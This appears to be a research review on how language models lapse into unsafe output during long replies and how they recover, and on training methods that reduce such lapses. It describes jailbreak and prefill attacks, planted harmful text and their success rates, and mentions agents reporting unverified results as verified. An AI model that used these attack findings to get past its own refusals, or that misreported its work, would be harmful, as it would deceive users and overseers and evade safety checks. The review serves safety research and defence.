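When Yang and colleagues made the reply begin with the word "Safety", the rate of harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer phrases about safety, of up to eight tokens, did not work consistently better than the single word. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token, without changing the words, reduced the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%.

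The shallow safety alignment view explains this well. Reasoning models nearly always begin their reasoning with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright". If safety training had mainly taught the original model to open with an apology, training it to open differently would remove much of the protection. This is some of the best evidence for that view from ordinary outputs, where no one has planted unsafe text.

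Still, the first word doesn't fully determine whether a reply is harmful. Replies that ended in a refusal usually opened with "Okay" as well, so something later must have separated them from the harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal score also dropped at the start of replies to harmless requests. And a larger drop didn't mean more harmful answers. Relative to the average strength of the signal, the gap between the reasoning and chat models widened by 189% in the 8-billion-parameter pair and by only 20% in the 7-billion-parameter pair, although the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave more harmful answers.

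The word "Safety" isn't a neutral replacement for "Okay" either, since a discussion of safety naturally follows it. Part of the improvement may come from helpful self-conditioning, in which a good opening makes good text more likely later. Forcing a neutral first word would have been a useful comparison.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found the drop in refusal just before the answer, not at the start of the reasoning, in the poorly aligned models it tested. The two findings differ on where refusal fails, but both describe an abrupt change, which doesn't look like a slow build-up of the model's own errors.

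### Does more reasoning make an answer less safe?

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models and found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is weak evidence that length causes harm, because a refusal can be short while a harmful answer usually needs detail. So the team also varied how long models in the DeepSeek-R1 family reasoned.

| Safe responses to harmful requests | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
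|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| No reasoning | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| A brief thought | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Forced to keep reasoning | 61.3% | 86.9% |

Removing the reasoning made the models much safer, as one would expect if the reasoning was where they went wrong. But making them reason for longer than usual also made them safer. If each extra stretch of reasoning simply made a lapse more likely, the longer reasoning in the last row should have produced the worst results.

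The way Jiang and colleagues extended the reasoning may explain part of this. Whenever a model tried to stop, the software removed the end marker and could add a word such as "Wait", until the model had tried ten times or written 10,000 tokens. Tsui found that adding "Wait" makes models correct mistakes they would otherwise leave. The extra safety may therefore come more from repeated prompts to reconsider than from length. Forced reasoning helped less on requests that used jailbreak techniques, raising the larger model's rate from 67.2% to 73.6% and the smaller one's from 48.8% to 52.0%.

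The team also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. On the direct harmful requests, 61% of unsafe reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of safe reasoning. On the jailbreak requests, the figures were 82% and 12%. A model's reasoning is therefore closely related to its answer, but these figures combine models of very different sizes and requests of different difficulty. A weak model may handle a request badly in both the reasoning and the answer without one causing the other. On the direct requests, 39% of unsafe reasoning still ended in a safe answer.

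Jiang and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models on 40,000 examples of safe reasoning and answers written by the 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses to direct requests rose from 46.6% to 62.3%, and its performance in mathematics and coding changed little. Training it instead on short, safe replies from GPT-3.5 raised the rate to 98.1%, but the model's score on one coding test fell from 40.4% to 17.4%.

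### Measuring one long answer

A single long answer would be the cleanest test of self-conditioning, because the user adds nothing after the request. None of these studies scored such an answer for safety block by block. The closest ones either measured factual accuracy, as Chakrabarti and Zhao and colleagues did, or tested diffusion models and had the judge score each reply as a whole.

Scoring safety block by block could mislead, because refusals end early. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests within one block and gives unsafe answers, each 20 blocks long, to the other ten. The lapse rate would be 10% in the first block and 100% in every later one, although no answer got worse as it went on. Researchers could avoid this by using reasonable requests that need long answers and give the model chances to stray, such as a request for a laboratory safety manual.

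They could then use the method that Yong and Bach applied to single sentences. The model would write the block containing the first lapse again until it produced a safe version of about the same length. It would then finish the answer from each version, and the difference in later lapses would show how much the first lapse affected them.

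## Can a model notice a lapse and recover?

When a model writes a harmful answer, its activations often indicate that the text is harmful, but the model usually continues. The amount of unsafe text that follows a lapse depends on the model's recovery rate, which is the probability that it returns to safe behaviour at the next step. Some of the evidence on recovery is about accuracy or staying on topic, but most studies of what happens inside models used harmful requests.

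### Why recovery matters as much as the first lapse

Suppose that at every step an output is either safe or in a lapse. From a safe step, the model lapses with probability a, and from a lapse it recovers with probability b. If s_t is the probability that the output is in a lapse at step t, then

s_{t+1} = s_t × (1 − b) + (1 − s_t) × a

In a long output, this settles at the point where the model enters lapses as often as it leaves them. There, (1 − s) × a = s × b, so the long-run share of unsafe output is

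s = a / (a + b)

The table shows three invented models that all have a = 0.5%.

| Recovery rate b | Average length of a lapse | In a lapse after 50 steps | After 500 steps | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 steps | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 20 steps | 8.6% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0% | Never ends | 22% | 92% | 100% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of a to b, so doubling the recovery rate lowers it as much as halving the rate of new lapses. When b is 5%, either change lowers the share from 9.1% to 4.8%. But recovery doesn't prevent a first lapse, and if a single lapse reveals dangerous information, stopping afterwards helps little.

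The chain leaves out several things that could make the outcome worse. A lapse stays in the record after the model recovers, where it may make new lapses more likely, and a user may build on it. Lapses may also become harder to recover from the longer they last. If the chance of recovery is 50% at the first step and halves with each further step, the model never recovers from about 29% of lapses. Such a model would eventually get stuck in a lapse, even though it recovers from half of them immediately.

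### How often do models recover?

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in real adversarial conversations. They asked 48 master's students to try to make Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, misbehave, and had a classifier label every message. Of 597 conversations, 202 contained an unsafe reply, and in 87 of those the model later gave a safe one. The lapses that ended lasted 1.6 turns on average. A larger classifier found fewer recoveries (in 66 of 193 conversations with an unsafe reply) and longer lapses (2.1 turns).

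The average of 1.6 turns covers only lapses that ended, so the recovery rate it implies, about 61% per turn, is too high. But students usually moved on once an attack had worked, so many conversations stopped before the model had much chance to recover. A safe reply counted as a recovery even if the student had only asked something harmless. The labels are also noisy, since the two classifiers agreed with human judgments of whole conversations only 77% and 70% of the time.

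Recovery may be much rarer under steadier pressure. Salmani and Lewis ran conversations with Llama, and the invented chain that matched Llama's averages in them had a recovery rate of only 5%.

Some scoring methods make recovery impossible to see. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested whether models could make a series of software calls in which each call used the previous call's result. After a first mistake, none of 580 wrong steps led to a right one. But the scoring compared each call with a fixed list of right answers, and a model that had gone wrong could no longer work out the values on that list. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have scored the same as one that never did. When the researchers instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the value the model actually had, earlier mistakes reduced accuracy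 by about 15% in one model and 32% in another. The experiment did not measure safety.

### Restarting in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model pushed off topic sometimes interrupts itself and starts again. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They chose a feature unrelated to the question and boosted it at every token of the answer, so their results concern drifting off topic, not safety.

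In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while boosting a feature for positions of the human body. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the boost was still on. They call this Endogenous Steering Resistance.

A judge model split each answer wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in about half of those, for a success rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, all had success rates below 1%. Without the disturbance, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers. The largest model did best, but the models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the reason. This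 scoring method also doesn't count cases where a model drifts back to the subject without saying so.

The team identified 26 features in Llama 3.3 70B whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that didn't. Setting these features to zero cut the self-correction success rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random features of similar activity did not lower it. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, although most of it remained without them. They don't simply signal off-topic text, since about half were more active when the text was on topic.

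In the control most relevant to self-conditioning, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings that the disturbed model had written and used them to start the same model's reply with the disturbance off. The model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. In comparable runs with the disturbance still on, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half. So reading its own bad text can be enough to make a model correct itself, which is the opposite of what the self-conditioning hypothesis predicts.

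Even so, the rate is low. If ten paragraphs of an answer remained, a 13.5% chance of restarting somewhere in them would be about 1.4% per paragraph. When the disturbed model was instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, and each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before. The model could evidently restart much more often than it did on its own.

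After a correction, the model also stayed on topic better than it normally did under the disturbance. The judge gave this text an average score of 54.5, compared with 8.7 for disturbed answers written from scratch and 30.4 for disturbed text that followed an on-topic opening of matching length. Earlier on-topic text therefore helps the model stay on topic. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this effect doesn't explain the further gain after a natural correction. But they studied only corrections that had improved the answer, and that selection alone would raise the score after a correction.

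### Inserting the assistant header again

For harmful answers, the strongest evidence of a hidden signal comes from *Any-Depth Alignment*. Zhang and colleagues used the assistant header, the special tokens that open the model's turn in a chat. They inserted it again partway through a harmful reply, on a temporary copy of the text, and used it in two ways:

- **Rethinking.** The model writes up to 20 tokens after the new header. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues.
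- **Probing.** A simple classifier reads the model's activations at the new header and decides whether the reply is harmful. If so, the software stops it.

The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out text across several families of models. Classifiers that read the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently and substantially less accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless replies were hard to tell apart at the very start, but they became easier to distinguish at the header as the reply went on.

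Refusals had almost disappeared after long stretches of planted unsafe text, and both methods restored most of them. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Refusals after 500 unsafe tokens | False refusals on seven ordinary benchmarks | False refusals on harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | 79% to 94% | 0% to 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Probing | 99.7% to 100% | 0% to 1.8% | 0.4% |

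The ranges cover different sets of questions. Rethinking also restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 unsafe tokens. The false refusal figures appear to include only alarms raised by the new check, so they would be in addition to the 14% of harmless but alarming requests that Gemma already refused.

The classifier may have partly learned the style of the misaligned GPT model that wrote both its harmful training text and the planted text. But style can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers did worse at the last ordinary token, where style was equally available. In a separate test, jailbreak prompts led Gemma to write the harmful text itself, and probing cut the jailbreaks' average success rate from over 50% to 2%.

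The false-alarm rates come from fairly short answers, and a long output needs many more checks. Checking a 128,000-token reply every 100 tokens takes 1,280 checks. Even if each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the software would wrongly stop about 12% of such replies when they were harmless. Some harmful text may also appear before a check stops the reply, probing requires access to the model's activations, and anyone who runs an open model can switch the checks off. Both methods end the reply, so they don't show that a model could return to a reasonable task and finish it safely.

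### Recognising a lapse without acting on it

A model could fail to recover because nothing inside it detects the lapse, or because something does but has too little effect on what it writes next. The header results suggest the second explanation. Rethinking worked less well on a DeepSeek model, which often continued the harmful answer after the new header, but probing still detected nearly all of the same text.

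A successful probe doesn't prove that the model itself uses the information. A model writing a harmful answer has to represent the subject somehow, and a classifier may pick up on that. Several experiments nevertheless suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps:

- *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that, of 200 harmful requests, 62 produced a readable danger signal inside the model but still ended in a harmful answer.
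- In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), strengthening the signal for harm did not produce refusals once the researchers had disabled the parts of the model that drive refusal.
- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing much of a model's ability to write harmful answers left its ability to detect and explain harm largely intact.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked at when a model turns recognition into refusal. They measured how strongly an internal state h favours refusing:

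R(h) = log Σ_r exp(z_r) − log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Here z is the score the state would give each token, r runs over words that begin refusals, and c runs over words that begin compliance. The change in R across each part of the network measures how much that part pushes towards refusal, and the team compared this push on harmful and harmless requests.

In 18 pairs of models, harmful requests were already easy to distinguish before post-training. Post-training did not consistently make this easier, but it strengthened the push towards refusal in all 18 pairs. In six reasoning models, harm stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, while the push towards refusal was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and then jumped at the start of the answer. The jump may partly reflect how the push was measured, since a model has little reason to write "I cannot" in the middle of its reasoning.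 But the pattern fits the finding that a new header brings refusals back.

A model may also recognise harm only once it has begun to write it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied three kinds of jailbreak on two small models. Two of the three hid the harm from the model while it read the request, but internal signs that it recognised the harm emerged as it wrote the reply. Internal signs of refusal also returned strongly for one of those two and for the third jailbreak, which had never hidden the harm, but apparently too late to change the answer.

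Similar failures occur when the mistake has nothing to do with safety. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted reasoning about an unrelated question into a model's own reasoning. Large models were almost perfect at identifying such passages as irrelevant when asked, but often kept following them when the passages appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures that the team read, the model reconsidered, but only within the wrong line of thought. Adding a phrase that began "But wait" helped most with wrong or misdirected reasoning, though accuracy in those cases still reached only about half its normal level. Tsui found a larger effect with "Wait".

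When agents fail at a task, the record of the run often contains evidence of the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents on research and programming tasks. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on. For example, one noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they often kept the false belief behind the problem, and the problem came back in another form. These runs can't show how often agents recover, because the sample excluded runs in which they recovered and succeeded.

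### What the four views make of the gap

The shallow alignment view explains these results best. If safety training mainly taught models to refuse at the start of a reply, they could recognise harm at any point but would rarely act on it until a header marked a new start.

The exposure-bias view can explain why a model doesn't stop writing unsafe text, since it had little training in stopping. But the signal of harm got clearer at the header as the unsafe text grew, when it should have weakened if unfamiliar text confused the model.

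On the inference view, a model can recognise that its text is harmful and still continue, because it infers that this speaker writes such text. A new header leaves the harmful text in the context, so it should restore few refusals unless the header itself is strong evidence that the careful Assistant is speaking. The high refusal rates after rethinking therefore count somewhat against this view, at least for a lapse within one reply.

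User persistence and text length explain little in these tests, because the user added nothing after the request and the header worked after both long and short passages. In conversations, however, safety still declines even though every reply already begins with a header. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations after a gradual build-up and found that they mostly looked acceptable, so a model in a long conversation may often fail to recognise the lapse, in which case a new header would help little.

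## Fixes that train the model on its own text

If models keep lapsing because training never covered their own lapses, one remedy is to train them on text they wrote themselves. Researchers have tried this since 2015, and two methods from 2026 apply it to safety. Both made models safer and usually reduced their abilities less than training on fixed replies did. But the tests used separate requests, so they don't show whether this training prevents drift in long outputs.

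### Mixing the model's tokens into the reference text

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, changes what the model reads during training but not what it has to predict. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) sets out the procedure for each position in a reference text:

1. The model samples a token, given the text so far.
2. With probability p, that token joins the text. Otherwise the reference token does.
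3. In either case, training makes the reference token more probable at that position.

The chance p of using the model's own token starts close to 0, which is nearly teacher forcing, and rises during training. In one schedule that Bengio and colleagues proposed, the chance of using the reference token at update i is k/(k + exp(i/k)). If k is 1,000, this chance is 99.9% at the start, 87% after 5,000 updates and 4% after 10,000.

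Suppose the reference text is "We flew to Paris" and the model's own token joins the text only at the second position.

| Text the model reads | Token it samples | Token that joins the text | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | They | We | We |
| We | took | took | flew |
| We took | a | to | to |
| We took to | work | Paris | Paris |

When the model has written "We took" but the reference sentence continues with "to Paris", training teaches it to write "to Paris", which doesn't fit the sentence it began. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that such training can reward a model for ignoring the context. If the model's own tokens help little in predicting the next target token, its best strategy is to predict whatever is common at that position.

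Suppose half of the training texts are "yes please" and half are "no thanks". With teacher forcing, the model learns that "please" always follows "yes". With scheduled sampling, there is a probability p that the first word the model reads is its own sample. If that sample is "yes", the target is equally likely to be "please" or "thanks". The best prediction therefore gives "please" after "yes" a probability of 1 − p/2, which is 75% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 1. At p = 1, a model that fits this training perfectly would follow "yes" with "thanks" half the time. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls scheduled sampling a winner of a 2015 captioning challenge but reports Huszár's view that it is an inconsistent way to train.

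Ignoring the context could help with safety because, if the reference reply is a refusal and the model samples a compliant first word, the target is still the rest of the refusal. But scheduled sampling gives the model no way to tell which parts of the text are lapses it should disregard and which parts it should build on.

### Asking an expert about the learner's own text

DAgger avoids this problem because its targets depend on what the learner has done. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences*, a 2018 paper on imitation learning, gives the steps in formulas. In round t, the program acts according to a mixture of the expert π* and the current learner π̂_t:

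π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

The expert then gives the action it would have taken in every state the learner reached. Training combines these answers with the data from all earlier rounds and selects the next learner to match the expert as closely as possible across all of it. For example, if the learner has written "yes", the expert gives "please" as the next word, whatever the original text said.

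The expert can be a person or a program. Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the expert when they trained a learner to play *Super Mario Bros.* For language models, the expert is usually another model, because a person could hardly supply the next token after every partial reply.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own replies, but a score for a whole reply doesn't say which words to change. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. A student model writes a reply y to a request x, and a teacher model gives its own next-token probabilities at each point in that reply. Training reduces

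L = E[ Σ_t D( p_T(· | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ) ]

where D is the KL divergence, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and E is the average over replies sampled from the student. Off-policy distillation can use the same divergence but takes y from the teacher or a fixed dataset.

Some versions swap the two distributions, which changes what the student learns most from. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the student has a 1% chance of stopping and the teacher has a 50% chance. The divergence is 1.61 as written above and 0.64 with the distributions swapped. The first version penalises the student more heavily for giving a low probability to something the teacher is likely to do. In both versions, if the loss covers the whole vocabulary, the student can learn to stop even if it never stopped in its own samples. Those samples only need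 to include harmful answers that the teacher would be likely to stop partway through.

### Distilling refusals from the same model

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied this to harmful requests. The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. In their method, OPSA, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The student is not given the instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour itself.

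The method works only if the instruction makes the teacher safer than the student. Fu and colleagues therefore tried 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. In a comparison of three instructions on three models, the instructions that did this more often also led to safer students.

The experiments used five reasoning models, trained on 40,000 prompts from the SafeChain dataset. The main baseline, ThinkSafe, also trains a model on its own text, but the model writes that text in advance, under an instruction to refuse harmful requests. A filter removes unsafe replies before ordinary fine-tuning, so the model gets no practice with its own lapses.

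| Model | Harmful answers: before, ThinkSafe, OPSA | Reasoning score: before, ThinkSafe, OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9%, 19.0%, 15.4% | 51.7, 44.3, 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2%, 13.8%, 3.9% | 71.4, 67.8, 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3%, 1.1%, 1.9% | 84.0, 83.3, 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3%, 42.0%, 32.3% | 61.2, 57.6, 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8%, 10.0%, 8.8% | 73.0, 71.1, 71.8 |

The harm figures average three tests, and the reasoning scores average five tests of mathematics, science and coding. OPSA led to fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe in four of the five models and higher reasoning scores in all five. It also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests in four models, though every model refused more harmless requests than before training. Qwen3-1.7B's refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose from 0% to 20.8%.

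These results don't isolate the effect of training on the model's own samples, because the two methods also use different losses. OPSA trains the model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while ThinkSafe trains it on one chosen token at a time. Applying OPSA's loss to ThinkSafe's fixed replies would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the samples.

The largest gains in the jailbreak tests were against prefills. When Fu and colleagues placed a short compliant phrase at the start of the model's reasoning, R1-Distill-1.5B gave harmful answers 53.2% of the time before training, 14.3% after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. Two of the Qwen3 models gave no harmful answers after OPSA. Training a model on its own replies can therefore make it safer even when someone else wrote the opening, though this opening was short and came before any harmful content. Against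 an attacker that kept revising its request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models.

### Matching the reply to a cleaner prompt

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used pairs of prompts instead of a general instruction. In the jailbreak experiments, the student receives a harmful request disguised as, say, a scene for a film, while a frozen copy of the same model receives the plain request. The student writes a reply, and the copy scores each token as if it were a reply to the plain request:

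δ_t = log p_S(y_t | disguised request, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log p_T(y_t | plain request, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

If the student gives a token a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 10%, δ_t is about 2.1, and training makes the token less probable. When the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, δ_t is negative and the token becomes more probable.

The baseline fine-tuned each model on fixed replies that the teacher had written to the plain prompts. Han and colleagues ran three kinds of test, each on three models:

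- **Agreeing with a user's wrong answer.** The average rate fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with the baseline and to 8.1% with on-policy training.
- **Jailbreaks.** Before training, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. Both methods reduced this to between 0% and 4%. The team then trained a new attacker against each model. It succeeded against about 12% of the requests in the baseline version of Qwen3-4B and 4% in that of Qwen3-8B, but against only 0% and 1% after on-policy training.
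- **Volunteering safety information.** An example is warning a parent who asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. On-policy training beat the baseline in two models and matched it in the third.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the trained attackers succeeded against the baseline. The results section gives an average of 5%, which fits the figures for the separate models, but the abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%. On-policy training does have an advantage on this test, but it is probably much smaller than the introduction suggests.

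The baseline version sometimes lost far more ability than the on-policy version. After jailbreak training, the baseline version of gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. But the baseline used a learning rate ten times higher, so larger updates may have caused some of the damage. The learning rates were closer when the model was trained not to agree with wrong answers. After that training, the baseline version lost 15 to 35 percentage points on these tests, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of its original scores.

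The exposure-bias view predicts gains from on-policy training, but these gains are weak evidence for that view. The prompts in each pair differ in what the user or system wrote, not in the model's earlier text. If users cause most of the drift, a method that makes a model less responsive to misleading user messages should also reduce it.

### Whose text has fewer side effects?

Training on a model's own text may also limit unintended changes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. Either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B had written the answers. The team then asked the fine-tuned models unrelated open-ended questions and counted misaligned replies, such as harmful advice.

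When the training prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned replies with two differently worded prompts, one of which asked for right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did better when trained on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not.

Unlike the OPSA comparison, this one changes who wrote the training text and keeps the loss the same. It suggests that unfamiliar writing causes some of the side effects of fine-tuning. But training on the model's own text didn't prevent them, and the experiment involved neither reinforcement learning nor long outputs.

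### A teacher that also loses its way

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher model's predictions to guide the student after it makes a mistake. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backtracking When It Strays* that these predictions are often unreliable, because the student's flawed text is unfamiliar to the teacher too. They call this reversed exposure bias. On reasoning problems, they compared the teacher's predictions after student text with its predictions after its own text, and found that the gap grew as the text got longer.

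Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest a similar problem in safety training. They compared the instructed teacher with the untrained student on 500 of the student's replies to harmful requests. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, which often answers harmful requests, so many of these replies were probably harmful. Once a harmful answer has begun, the teacher seems to continue it much as the student would, despite the instruction to refuse. The teacher can still have a useful chance of stopping when the divergence is small, but the training signal for late recovery is likely to be weak. If the teacher's own alignment is shallow, on-policy distillation may make the student's alignment shallow too.

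Wang and colleagues get round this by letting the teacher start from sound text. Their method concerns accuracy, not safety, and works as follows:

1. The student reasons step by step, and the teacher scores each step by the average log-probability it gives the tokens, converted back to a probability.
2. If the score falls below a threshold, the software looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply.
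3. The teacher writes a correct continuation from just before that step.
4. The training example joins the student's flawed reasoning, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction.

The threshold is γ₀ × exp(−αH), where H measures the teacher's uncertainty and γ₀ and α are constants. It is therefore lower where several next steps would be reasonable.

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a student with 4 billion parameters averaged 66.6% across three mathematics tests, compared with 59.4% for the best baseline. With a stronger teacher, the scores were 77.6% and 75.1%. To measure the effect of the flawed text, the team trained on the sound reasoning and correction alone. On a set of 30 competition problems with eight attempts at each, accuracy fell from 34.2% (82 correct attempts) to 32.1% (77). It fell by about the same amount on two other tests. Practice at correcting visible mistakes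 therefore seems to help, but the evidence is weak. Having the teacher start from sound text made a slightly larger difference than including the flawed text.

A safety version could work the same way, with the teacher writing a refusal or a safe continuation from a point before the first lapse. It would have to leave the unsafe passage out of the loss so that the model learned only the correction.

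### What if lapses are rare?

All these methods depend on the student making mistakes during training, and mistakes were common in a related accuracy task. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to retrieve, one at a time, the passages needed to answer a question. Each retrieved passage, right or wrong, became part of the next query. On questions that needed four passages, 70% of the retrieval histories contained a wrong passage by the third step.

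The team used a form of DAgger. In each pass through the data, the current model retrieved its own passages, and the team used the known answers to supply the right next passage, even after the model made mistakes. They then gave this model and a teacher-forced one the same 3,403 histories.

| Wrong passages in the history | Right next passage, teacher-forced | Right next passage, trained on its own histories |
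|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

Almost all the improvement came after mistakes. Deleting the wrong passages raised the teacher-forced model's success on the affected histories from 20.8% to 32.1%, but raised the on-policy model's only from 33.1% to 35.3%. Deletion also shortened the histories, so this isn't a perfect control, but it is strong evidence that on-policy training can reduce the harm that a model's own errors do to its later accuracy.

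A model gets far less practice with lapses from refusals. If it lapses in one reply in 1,000, three passes through OPSA's 40,000 prompts would produce at most about 120 lapses. Successful training also makes lapses rarer. If half of a model's replies contain a lapse at first, and that share halves after every 1,000 replies, the model will produce only about 1,000 replies with lapses (500 + 250 + 125 and so on), however long training continues. DAgger keeps the earlier examples, but methods that train only on fresh samples discard them.

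This matters less if lapses stay rare in use. But a new jailbreak or an unusually long conversation could make lapses common again, and the model would have had little training in recovering from them.

The OPSA results are consistent with this weakness. Qwen3-8B gave the fewest harmful answers before training, and it was the only model for which OPSA did not reduce them more than ThinkSafe did. But it also had the least room to improve, so this is weak evidence. Han and colleagues produced lapses with jailbreaks that often worked and, for the Qwen3 models, more random sampling. Developers of models that rarely fail such tests would need stronger attacks or planted lapses.

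Qiu and colleagues compared planted mistakes with the model's own. The teacher-forced model's first five passages contained all the evidence for 44.6% of questions. Planting wrong passages in the training histories raised this to 47.9%, and using the model's own mistakes from a single collection raised it to 48.4%. Collecting new mistakes as the model changed gave 50.5%. Each of these figures comes from one training run. Over five runs, the last method averaged 49.3%, so its advantage over a single collection may be about one point. In this task, planted mistakes provided much of the benefit of the model's own.

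### Could this training make drift worse?

If a model's own text contains lapses, training on it might seem likely to make them more common. Whether it does depends on how the training uses the text. Suppose a model simply learns to reproduce its own unselected samples. The average push on its parameters is

Σ_y p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual samples push the model in different directions, but the pushes cancel out on average. Dubiński and colleagues had to discard every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers would change it noticeably.

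Experiments over many rounds of training mostly agree. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as misalignment, superstitious optimism or excessive agreement with users. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the altered model's outputs, then fine-tuned another fresh copy on the new model's outputs, and so on. A judge scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the team counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

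Traits usually stayed level or faded. When the models wrote documents instead of chat replies, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Some cases of amplification in chat did not recur when the team changed the random seed. Amplification tended to make the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

With direct preference optimisation, by contrast, the traits could grow until they reached an extreme, often while the text remained fairly coherent. In each round, the team trained the latest model to prefer its own recent replies to those of the original model, so it moved further from the original every time. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented this growth, because each restarted model could only copy its predecessor.

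OPSA and On-Policy Consistency Training carry less of this risk because a frozen teacher supplies the training targets for situations drawn from the student's text. The student therefore learns to correct its lapses rather than imitate them. The risk is greater when users' preferences or a scoring procedure determine which replies to reinforce and happen to favour ones with lapses. Roe and colleagues tested only single questions, so they measured whether a trait grew from one model to the next, not whether it grew within a conversation.

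### Testing late in a long output

None of these studies measured whether training kept a model safe late in a long output. Fu and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens in their main safety tests but gave each reply a single verdict. In their jailbreak tests, a model could write up to 16,384 tokens, including its reasoning, but they gave the judge at most 1,024 tokens of the final answer. Han and colleagues limited the student's training replies to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Training on the opening of a reply may not help much thousands of tokens later, especially if the teacher's guidance weakens after the first few dozen tokens.

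Han and colleagues' method could be adapted to target drift directly. The student would read a long conversation containing its own earlier lapses, and the teacher would read the same conversation with those lapses corrected. Training would push the student to reply as if the lapses had never happened. Giving the teacher clean text would also avoid the problem that Wang and colleagues describe, at least at the start of the reply.

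Researchers could check whether training reduced self-conditioning by running the corrected-history test for refusals before and after training. It did if refusals rose mainly after the history with lapses. If they rose equally after both histories, the model only became more cautious in general.

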